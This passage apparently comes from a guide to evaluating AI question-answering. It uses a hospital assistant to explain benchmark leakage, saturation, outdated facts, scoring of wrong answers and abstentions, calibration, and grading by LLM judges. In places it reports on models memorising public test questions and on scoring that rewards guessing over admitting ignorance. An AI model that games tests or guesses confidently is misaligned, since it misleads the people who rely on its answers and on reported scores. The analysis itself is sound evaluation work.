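Test questions and answers on the web can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then reproduce the answers without being more reliable on similar questions. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its overall index of model ability to prevent gaming.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the others private. Models that had memorised the published questions should score higher on those than on the private ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, compares the two scores for 86 models. The public and private scores have a correlation of 0.991, where 1 would mean that the public scores predict the private ones perfectly. On average, the public scores are 0.2 points lower, on a scale from −100 to 100 that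 subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

The average difference is better evidence here than the correlation. If every model had gained ten points on the public questions, the correlation would be just as high, but the average difference would be ten points. The observed difference of −0.2 rules out a large general boost on the public questions.

This result doesn't rule out that a particular model was trained on the public questions. If a single developer had trained on them and gained ten points, the average over 86 models would change by only 0.12 points. A correlation of 0.991 also allows individual models to differ from the overall pattern. If the scores had an assumed standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 points, a model's private score would typically differ from the prediction by 30 × √(1 − 0.991²), or about 4 points.

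Timing also limits what the comparison can show. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version, so the current public questions were presumably new to the web in October, and models that already existed could hardly have memorised them from there. At launch, the comparison therefore mostly confirms that the public questions are about as hard as the private ones. It will be a better test of leakage once it includes newer models, but it can't show whether the old 600 questions had leaked or detect wrong reference answers that occur in both parts.

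Private questions can still leak, and outsiders can't check their reference answers. To test a commercial model, the hospital usually has to send the questions to the company's servers, so it needs a contract that forbids training on them. The team can also spoil the set without a leak, because each time it rewrites the assistant's instructions to fix a failed question, the instructions suit those 1,000 questions slightly better than they suit the questions staff will ask later. The team should therefore hold back some questions and use them only for a final check before a release.

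### When models reach the ceiling

A test that all leading models pass can no longer rank them, a condition known as saturation. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its index in September 2026 for this reason. It kept the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, in the index for only about five months, from August 2025 to January 2026.

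A test's easy questions can be removed or replaced without dropping the whole test. Artificial Analysis now counts only 40 of the 70 research-level physics problems in CritPt toward its index, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. It revised AA-Omniscience more extensively, removing saturated questions and the 600 published ones, adding new questions, and repairing some that were ambiguous or wrong. This reduced the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. The highest accuracy on the new set is 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

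Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the first version, although the models are the same. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the test's owner removes 500 that every model gets right, its accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two versions directly. A team that revises its test should also run the older models on the new version, or it may mistake the effect of the revision for a decline in model accuracy.

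Removing easy questions also raises the share of faulty ones among the rest, as Guo's formula shows. The repairs in v1.1 counteract this, but Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many faults it found.

A hospital has much less reason to worry about saturation. It wants to know how often the assistant will give staff a wrong answer, and easy questions are a large part of what staff ask. If it removed the ones the assistant gets right, the assistant would look worse than it is. After a year of faultless answers about brand names, the team could reasonably test fewer of those questions, as long as it still weights them by their real share of what staff ask.

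### When the facts change

Saturation takes time, but a reference answer can become wrong overnight when a fact changes, and so can a model's answer. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, a chatbot gave £7,500 as the typical threshold for declaring donations to parties, although the threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023.

More recent chatbots still make this kind of mistake. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the replies by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to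 democracy.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. However, some presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, as though one nation's rule applied everywhere. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples:

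- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 a week as the payment to asylum seekers. The rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.
- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. (The women's team won the European Championship in both years.)
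- On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526, but that total included 1 August.

Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, proposes that chatbots check live, authoritative sources when a fact may have changed. The last example suggests this may not be enough, because Gemini had current figures and still got the answer wrong.

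Because chatbots' replies change from day to day, a single test run can overstate a chatbot's reliability. Repeating the questions daily for ten weeks yields up to 1,540 replies from each chatbot, but they still cover only about 22 subjects that Full Fact selected. The study is therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general.

Full Fact also differs from Artificial Analysis in making its test questions public. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it promises a test that others can audit, and its first report includes the 22 questions with their benchmark answers. Anyone can dispute an answer, but a developer could also correct a model's answers to those questions and improve little else. Changing facts reduce this risk somewhat, because a memorised answer about the prime minister or a benefit rate will eventually be wrong.

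A hospital's antibiotic policy may differ between children's and adult wards, just as guidance may differ between the four nations. The question should name the ward, or the reference answer should require the reply to mention the difference.

For facts that change, each reference answer needs an expiry date. A brand name might stay valid for two years, while the dose of a newly approved drug might need checking every three months. After the expiry date, the question doesn't count until a pharmacist renews the answer. But if a regulator cuts a limit from 40 mg to 20 mg in March and the next check is due in September, the grader will mark the right answer wrong for six months. The team can shorten that gap by tagging every question with the drugs it mentions, so that a safety notice about a drug prompts an immediate check.

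The team should also number each edition of the set and record which grader marked the replies, since AA-Omniscience alone has had three grading models in 2026. If the team keeps the old reference answers and the assistant's dated replies, it can re-mark the replies from March to September with 20 mg as the reference answer and see whether the assistant ever switched to the new limit.

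## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Suppose a grader marks 840 of the assistant's replies to the hospital's 1,000 questions as correct, 60 as wrong and 100 as abstentions. The team can compute several scores from these counts, and the assistant looks excellent on some and poor on others.

### Five scores from three counts

In these formulas, c is the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong ones and a the number of abstentions.

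| Score | Formula | Hospital's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c ÷ (c + w + a) | 84% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c ÷ (c + w) | 93.3% |
| F-score | 2c ÷ (2c + 2w + a) | 88.4% |
| Hallucination rate | w ÷ (w + a) | 37.5% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) ÷ (c + w + a) | 78 |

Wei and colleagues used the first three for SimpleQA. Accuracy on attempted questions is 100% minus the error rate, so 93.3% right means 6.7% wrong. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, an average that stays closer to the lower one.

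Artificial Analysis reports the last two for AA-Omniscience, along with accuracy. Its grader also has a fourth mark, "partially correct", for replies such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. The formulas count these among the replies that weren't correct, but not among the wrong ones. A hospital should be wary of copying this, because if the assistant gives the right dose but leaves out that patients may take the drug for only three days, a partial mark keeps a dangerous reply out of the error count.

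The hallucination rate is the easiest of the five to misread. A rate of 37.5% doesn't mean that 37.5% of the assistant's answers are false. There were 160 questions on which it failed to give the correct answer, and on 60 of those it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. The rate ignores how often the assistant gets into that position, as two invented competitors show:

| Assistant | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Attempts that were wrong | Hallucination rate |
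|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's | 840 | 60 | 100 | 6.7% | 37.5% |
| A better-informed one | 960 | 20 | 20 | 2.0% | 50% |
| A badly informed one | 200 | 80 | 720 | 28.6% | 10% |

The badly informed assistant has the lowest hallucination rate but makes the most errors. Sources also define "hallucination rate" differently. In OpenAI's post about their work, Kalai and colleagues use it to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 6% for the hospital's assistant.

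### What a wrong answer should cost

The net score takes away one point for each wrong answer. A test can set any other penalty, so let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p. If a model has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − p × (1 − q)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if q is greater than p × (1 − q), which rearranges to

q > p ÷ (1 + p)

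The last column gives the hospital assistant's score per 100 questions at each penalty:

| Penalty p | Answering pays above | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84 |
| 1 | 50% | 78 |
| 3 | 75% | 66 |
| 9 | 90% | 30 |
| 14 | 93.3% | 0 |
| 99 | 99% | −510 |

The score reaches zero at p = 14 because the assistant gives 14 correct answers for every wrong one. A model scores above zero only if its accuracy on attempted questions is higher than the threshold. None of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in 2024 came near the 90% needed at p = 9, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, reached 47%.

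A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer 0, it pays to answer only when more than 75% sure, just as with a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and on who uses it. A hospital has one application and knows its users, so its pharmacists can at least estimate the harm. They might set the penalty at p = 1 for brand names and p = 99 for maximum doses, so one wrong dose would cancel out 99 correct ones. They may disagree about the 99, but reporting plain accuracy amounts to setting the penalty at zero.

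### Why the F-score still rewards guessing

The F-score appears to balance knowledge against caution. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets only 19% of all questions right, but 80% of those it attempts, has about the same score. However, the F-score also rewards some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right.

To see why, take one question on which the model is unsure, and let F be the score it would get by leaving that question blank. An abstention adds 1 to the bottom of the formula. An answer adds 2 to the bottom, and on average 2q to the top. Working through the inequality, answering raises the expected score whenever

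q > F ÷ 2

The threshold can therefore never be higher than 50%. Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with pointing out the problem, prove that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always helps. Under the formula, less likely guesses can also help, because the threshold falls with the F-score. The threshold is 44% for the hospital's assistant, and a model with an F-score of 30% would raise it by giving any answer it is more than 15% sure of.

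Suppose the supplier retrains the assistant to guess on the 100 questions it used to leave blank, and it gets 45 right and 55 wrong. Its accuracy rises from 84% to 88.5% and its F-score from 88.4% to 88.5%, but its errors increase from 60 to 115. The net score falls by only one point, to 77, while the score at p = 9 falls from 30 to −15.

The choice of score also changed rankings on SimpleQA in 2024. GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.4% to 35.0%. But GPT-4o was wrong on 60.8% of all questions and Claude on 36.1%, because Claude declined to answer about a third of them. Calculated from these figures, the net scores (percentage right minus percentage wrong) were about −23 for GPT-4o and −7 for Claude.

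### Does accuracy-only scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring an abstention the same as a wrong answer rewards guessing, and that this helps to explain why hallucinations persist after post-training. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Developers use test scores to choose between training data, methods and finished models, so they tend to select the options that lead to more guessing.

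The argument depends on how common such scoring is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. An admission of ignorance could get 3 or 4 under its instructions, and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6. The researchers conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

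The 2025 post compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%), but it got 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for the newer model. The newer model declined to answer 52% of the questions, and o4-mini declined 1%.

For the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran the comparison again. They first asked the questions as usual, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. The results, in per cent of all questions:

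| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Once both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. It had scored lower earlier because it was more cautious, so the accuracy ranking had reflected each model's willingness to guess. Its caution was also justified, because fewer than one in ten of the extra answers it gave after the instruction were right. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, which raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points.

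The same paper tests whether accuracy would lead a developer to reject a useful safeguard. The researchers had four leading models of the time answer each SimpleQA question twice. The model then compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the results (on a scale of 100) were:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard |
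|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would drop the safeguard in all four cases, even though it improves the net score. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which existing tests state in each question how errors and abstentions are scored. With the scoring stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty above zero. At a penalty of zero, the researchers used a different safeguard, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, and this also improved every model's score.

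Even without the safeguard, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 when the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1. But when the prompt offered the larger credits that match penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. A hospital therefore can't rely on a stated scoring rule alone to make a model careful enough.

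Kalai and colleagues argue that better models won't solve the problem, because some questions have no available answer, so even a very capable model can't always be right. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since a model graded on accuracy still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

They concede that users rarely state a penalty with their questions, so a test with open rubrics is less like ordinary use. This matters less for the hospital, whose team writes the standing instructions sent with every question and can state the penalty there. They also accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is crude. A tenfold overdose and a dose 5% too high both count as wrong, and a reply such as "I would guess 20 mg, but check" gets no separate mark.

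Scoring by accuracy probably does create an incentive to guess, but how much of models' guessing it causes is unclear. Guessing provably raises expected accuracy, but this does not prove that a given model guesses because its developers pursued accuracy. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet abstained from about 75% of the questions and GPT-4o from 1%, although their developers presumably cared about many of the same leaderboards. GPT-5-mini also abstains often, even though it was developed while accuracy was the dominant measure, so developers can resist the incentive.

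### Rankings on AA-Omniscience

Unlike most tests, AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, though it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. At its launch in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5 (high), the version set to reason at length, tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5 (high) had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all the questions.

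The same calculation works for other models. The accuracy and hallucination rates here come from the paper and from the Jackson and colleagues launch article, and the last two columns follow from them, leaving partial answers aside:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
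| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

GPT-5 (high) ties for first on accuracy but ranks poorly on hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but when it answered, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. The last column is more useful to someone reading an answer, because a model's refusals on other questions don't make that answer more likely to be correct.

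Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored 0 and come fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error. Under the penalty rule, that would lower the confidence at which answering is worthwhile to 33%, whereas a hospital would want to raise it. The current ranking is reasonable if each error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, because a model that is wrong more often than right is then worse than no model.

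Scores have since risen a great deal. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed these leaders on v1.1:

- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.
- Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.
- Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was next with 11%.

These scores aren't comparable with those from the launch, because the revision removed the easiest questions. The rise from 4.8 to 54 therefore probably understates the progress.

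Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68 and net score of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and only 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly, because its net score would then have put it in the top three.

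With a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130. This comparison is a little unfair because Fable might have abstained more if the prompt had stated the penalty. Still, a hospital that picked the most accurate model for a task where errors are dangerous would get over four times as many wrong answers as it would with Carbon, at least on difficult questions that the models answer from memory.

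### How to measure calibration

A model needs a good estimate of q to follow the penalty rule. A model that is 80% likely to be right but acts as if it were 95% sure will sometimes answer when it should abstain. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways.

The first is to ask. The prompt requests a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The tester then groups answers by stated confidence and works out how many in each group were right. Suppose the hospital does this for the assistant's 900 attempted answers (the confidence figures are invented):

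| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap | Points at p = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 582 | 97% | 2 | 420 |
| 95% | 200 | 178 | 89% | 6 | −20 |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 | −100 |

The expected calibration error, a common measure that averages the gaps weighted by the number of answers, is 3.8 percentage points. Even with this small average gap, overconfidence lowers the assistant's score. At p = 9, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. It answers the questions in the middle group because it claims 95% confidence, but it loses points because only 89% of those answers are right. If it abstained on both lower groups, its total would rise from 300 to 420. The team could get the same result by withholding those answers or passing them to a pharmacist.

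The second method measures a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer, rather than by what it reports about itself. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, with the model set to vary its answers, and took the most frequent one. In a well-calibrated model, an answer that comes up 70 times out of 100 should be right about 70% of the time. Accuracy rose with frequency for all four OpenAI models they tested, and for o1-preview accuracy roughly matched frequency. In both methods, the larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

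Repetition requires 100 answers instead of one, and the result depends on how those answers are compared. Wei and colleagues matched answers by their exact text, which would count "20 mg" and "20 milligrams" as different answers and make the model look less certain than it is. Repetition also can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If the assistant learned the old limit thoroughly, for example, it will answer "40 mg" all 100 times.

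Some tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, report calibration error as a sign of how much a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues object that this measure can be completely misleading. A model that gets every answer wrong has a perfect calibration error of zero if it always states 0% confidence. If it got every answer right and still stated 0% confidence, it would have the worst possible calibration error.

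They suggest checking how the model acts on its uncertainty instead. The tester asks the model the same questions at different confidence thresholds, telling it to answer only if it is more than 50%, 75% or 90% sure. To pass, a model should abstain more as the threshold rises, and be right on more than 90% of the questions it still answers at the 90% threshold. The four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more at higher thresholds, but their negative scores at p = 9 without the safeguard mean that fewer than 90% of their answers were right.

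## Grading short answers by machine

The hospital's counts of 840 correct replies, 60 wrong ones and 100 abstentions are only as accurate as the grader that produced them. A grader receives each question with its stored reference answer and the assistant's reply. It marks the reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, or, in some designs, gives it a score between 0 and 1.

A grader makes a *strict error* when it marks a correct answer wrong, and a *lenient error* when it marks a wrong answer correct. Strict errors understate the assistant's accuracy, while lenient errors hide wrong doses that could injure someone.

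Even a grader that rarely rejects right answers can make a good assistant look much less accurate. If the assistant attempts 900 questions and gets 20 wrong, its true error rate is 2.2%. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of the 880 right answers adds about 18 false errors, which raises the measured rate to 4.2%, nearly double the true rate. A team can correct for this if it knows how often its grader rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones.

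### Four ways to compare a reply with a reference

Take a question about a daily limit with the reference answer "20 mg", and the reply "The limit is 20 milligrams a day."

*Exact match* accepts a reply only if it is the same as the reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters, so it marks this one wrong.

*Word overlap* gives partial credit for shared words. The usual measure, token F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If the reference answer is "20 mg", a correct seven-word reply that says "20 milligrams" shares only "20" and scores 2 × 1 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22%. The dangerous reply "40 mg" shares "mg" and scores 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2), or 50%. Containment, a looser rule, accepts any reply that includes the reference answer. It still rejects "20 milligrams", but accepts "The limit was 20 mg and is now 40 mg."

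A *learned equivalence model* is a fairly small model trained on examples to detect whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. If the correct answer is "20 mg", it would probably accept "20 milligrams", but it might also accept "40 mg" because it looks so similar.

An *LLM judge* reads all three texts along with written instructions. It can handle answers given in a different unit or as a full sentence, and it should reject "40 mg".

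Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared such graders on 998 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of replies that older systems such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to general-knowledge questions. Two people independently looked up the facts behind 400 of the answers, without seeing the reference answers, and a third settled the 44 cases in which they disagreed. That left 272 correct answers and 112 wrong ones, which the researchers weighted to represent all 998. For graders that give partial scores, the lenient error is the average score of the wrong answers, and the strict error is the average shortfall from full marks on the correct ones. In per cent:

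| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | 82.1 | 41.6 |
| Word overlap (token F1) | 6.9 | 66.6 | 36.8 |
| Containment | 5.8 | 28.4 | 17.1 |
| BEM, a learned equivalence model | 39.5 | 15.3 | 27.4 |
| PEDANTS, a learned equivalence model | 31.8 | 16.4 | 24.1 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| LLM judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 6.2 | 16.9 | 11.6 |
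| LLM judge, correct or wrong only | 2.7 | 19.8 | 11.2 |

The LLM judges had the lowest average error, but they still rejected many correct answers. Exact match did better in the researchers' pilot study, missing 42% of correct answers instead of 82%, probably in part because the pilot's prompt told the models to give only a concise answer. A hospital could prompt its assistant the same way, but then it would no longer be testing the replies that staff see.

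### What agreement between graders can't show

LLM judges look much better in other studies. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on only two. Calderon and colleagues compared a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with one built on GPT-5, and the two agreed on 98.2% of replies. Most of the disagreements involved the marks "partially correct" and "other", which the researchers left out of their analysis. Grading by hand would hardly have been practical for them, since they had more than 4 million replies.

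Two graders can agree and both be wrong. If the stored limit is still 40 mg when it should be 20 mg, both will mark the correct reply, "20 mg", as wrong, and this counts as agreement. A person who only compares replies with the stored answers will make the same mistake.

Agreement also tends to be high when most replies are easy to mark. If an assistant gets 95% of questions right, a program that marks every reply correct will agree with a perfect grader 95% of the time, even though it misses every wrong reply. Separate rates for strict errors (right replies marked wrong) and lenient errors (wrong replies marked right), measured against people who look up the facts, are more informative.

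### Replies that confuse a judge

Haas and colleagues went looking for replies that SimpleQA's grader handled badly. They collected replies from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times, at a setting that makes its output vary widely. Then they read the replies whose ten marks disagreed most. Four kinds kept coming up:

| Kind of reply | Example | What the marks disagreed about |
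|---|---|---|
| Right answer with extra detail | Names the right governor of Assam for part of 1949, then adds his dates in office | Correct or wrong |
| Approximate number | Says that an astronomer could classify 180 stars an hour (stored answer: 200) | Correct or wrong |
| Claim that the information can't be found | Reports no Colombian footballer of that name in the major databases | Attempted or not |
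| Soft refusal | Says that the series *Severance* never states exactly how long a character worked in his department (stored answer: 7 years) | Attempted or not |

This method can find weak spots, but it doesn't show how often the grader fails in normal use, because the setting exaggerates disagreement. It also misses any mistake that the grader makes all ten times.

To make the grading of numbers more consistent, SimpleQA Verified specifies accepted ranges, which don't always make grading more lenient. For a correct answer of around 200, the tolerance is only about 1%, so 180 stars an hour would presumably still be wrong, but the grader should now mark it wrong every time.

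For the other three kinds, Haas and colleagues rewrote the grader's instructions, expanding them from 963 words to 1,124. The grader now considers only the part of a reply that directly answers the question. A reply that mentions several possible answers without identifying one as the most likely counts as not attempted. Without this rule, a model could list five doses and get credit if one was right. A reply that gives the right answer but expresses uncertainty counts as correct. The instructions also include more examples of soft refusals.

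Grading only the direct answer is reasonable for a trivia test. In the hospital, it would mean marking a reply correct even if it gave the right limit and then falsely added that the drug is safe with alcohol. To catch such errors, the team also has to check the reply's other statements, usually without a stored answer for each.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

EVOUNA includes marks that record whether each answer agreed with the reference answers. Feng and colleagues checked these marks against the facts and estimated that about 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct, but only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

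In the pilot, the researchers checked the reference answers to 52 questions. They found the answers acceptable for 38 questions, partly wrong for 11 and impossible to settle for 3. Some reference answers were out of date and others were incomplete. For example, one question asked where a river begins and ends, but its reference answer gave only where it ends.

An LLM judge given only the reference is limited by these gaps. The researchers had LLM judges score 26 earlier answers that EVOUNA had marked wrong but people found correct. The average scores were 0.29 to 0.34 when the judges were given only the references, and 0.65 to 0.78 when they were given facts from an outside source.

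*FactForm*, the grader that Feng and colleagues built on this finding, works as follows:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question alone. A second call condenses the results into a short factual note.
2. The judge fills in a form. It records whether the reply commits to one answer, whether that answer matches a reference and, if not, whether the note supports or contradicts it. If the answer differs from the references and the note doesn't help, the judge falls back on what it learned in training. It also records any false statement about the thing asked.
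3. A program converts the form into a score. A reference match gets 1. Without a match, support from the note gets 1 and a contradiction gets 0. If only the judge's own knowledge is left, "correct" gets 0.75, "unsure" 0.5 and "incorrect" 0. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter.
4. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's own estimate of the chance that a careful fact-checker would accept the reply.

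Suppose the reference answer is still 40 mg, but the assistant replies "20 mg" and the note confirms it. The form gives a score of 1. If the judge's estimate is 90%, the final score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A judge that saw only the reference answer would have marked the reply wrong.

The searches leave out the reply because including it could bias the results. A search for "40 mg", for example, might turn up an old page that supports the old limit. Leaving out the reply also means the same note can be used for every reply to a question.

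FactForm's strict error on the 998 answers was 8.2%, about half that of the best LLM judge in the table, and its lenient error was 7.3%. The improvement is therefore all on the strict side, and the judge that could only choose between correct and wrong let through far fewer wrong answers (2.7%). At these rates, on the hospital's 840 right replies and 60 wrong ones:

| Grader | Right replies rejected | Wrong replies accepted |
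|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, correct or wrong only | 166 | 2 |
| FactForm | 69 | 4 |

If pharmacists recheck every reply that the grader rejects, they will find the right replies it rejected but not the wrong ones it accepted. The hospital might then prefer the simpler grader, even though its pharmacists would have to recheck about 224 replies instead of 125. With well-maintained reference answers, both graders should reject fewer right replies.

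FactForm has other limits. When a reply matches the reference, FactForm accepts it without checking the note, so if both give the outdated 40 mg, the reply will normally get full marks. Where references were mostly complete, as in the pilot, the simpler judge was more accurate, with an average error of 4.6% against FactForm's 6.9%. The main results also come from a single judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Feng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra instead, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges.

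Adding just the note to the ordinary judges lowered their average error by 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points, about half of FactForm's advantage. That part of the method is easy to copy. The full method costs about $3.40 per 1,000 answers, compared with $0.80 for an ordinary judge, so price is unlikely to keep a hospital from using it.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides further evidence that what a judge can read matters more than which model does the judging. It tested how well three judges, with prices that differed 10- to 17-fold, found unsupported statements in text. Their balanced accuracy (where 50% is chance) was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document and at least 77.5% with it. A reference answer also helped on questions with a single answer.

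Wikipedia would be a poor source for drug doses, so the hospital would have to take its notes from elsewhere. If the reference answers come from its own dosing guide, a note from the same guide would repeat any mistake in those answers. The regulator's current product information would be a better source.

### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge can also reject a reply that matches the reference because the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges for this problem on questions from four public sets. They replaced each reference answer with a false one. For a question about a goalkeeper, "Gianluigi Buffon" became "Jens Lehmann", or simply another person's name from the same set. Each question had two full-sentence replies, one agreeing with the original reference and one with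 the false reference. The judge had to mark both replies according to whichever reference appeared in its prompt.

The table shows results for five of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions. The first two columns give the percentage of marks that followed the reference answer, before and after the researchers replaced it with a random answer of the same type. The last column gives the drop, in percentage points, when they replaced it with a plausible false answer.

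| Judge | Original reference | Random false reference | Drop with a plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 13.2 |

Half of the replies match the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The judges did worst on false replies that matched the false reference, which they often rejected. Llama scored 36.2%, so even if it rejected every matching reply, it must also have accepted at least 28% of the replies that contradicted the reference.

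The researchers then used each judge's own wrong answers as the false references, and the drop almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow the instructions, and the drop came from the conflict between the false references and what they had learned. It was larger when the false answer was a famous person and smaller on questions about facts that change quickly.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. On SciQ with random false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points under the standard prompt, by 34.1 points when the prompt insisted more firmly on the reference, and by 66.2 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

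Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges have the same weakness. Their evidence supports this for model size, since some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen did far better than the ordinary one. Current leading models may well be as reliable as GPT-5 here, but test builders don't always grade with the strongest available model. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the search questions in the FACTS tests.

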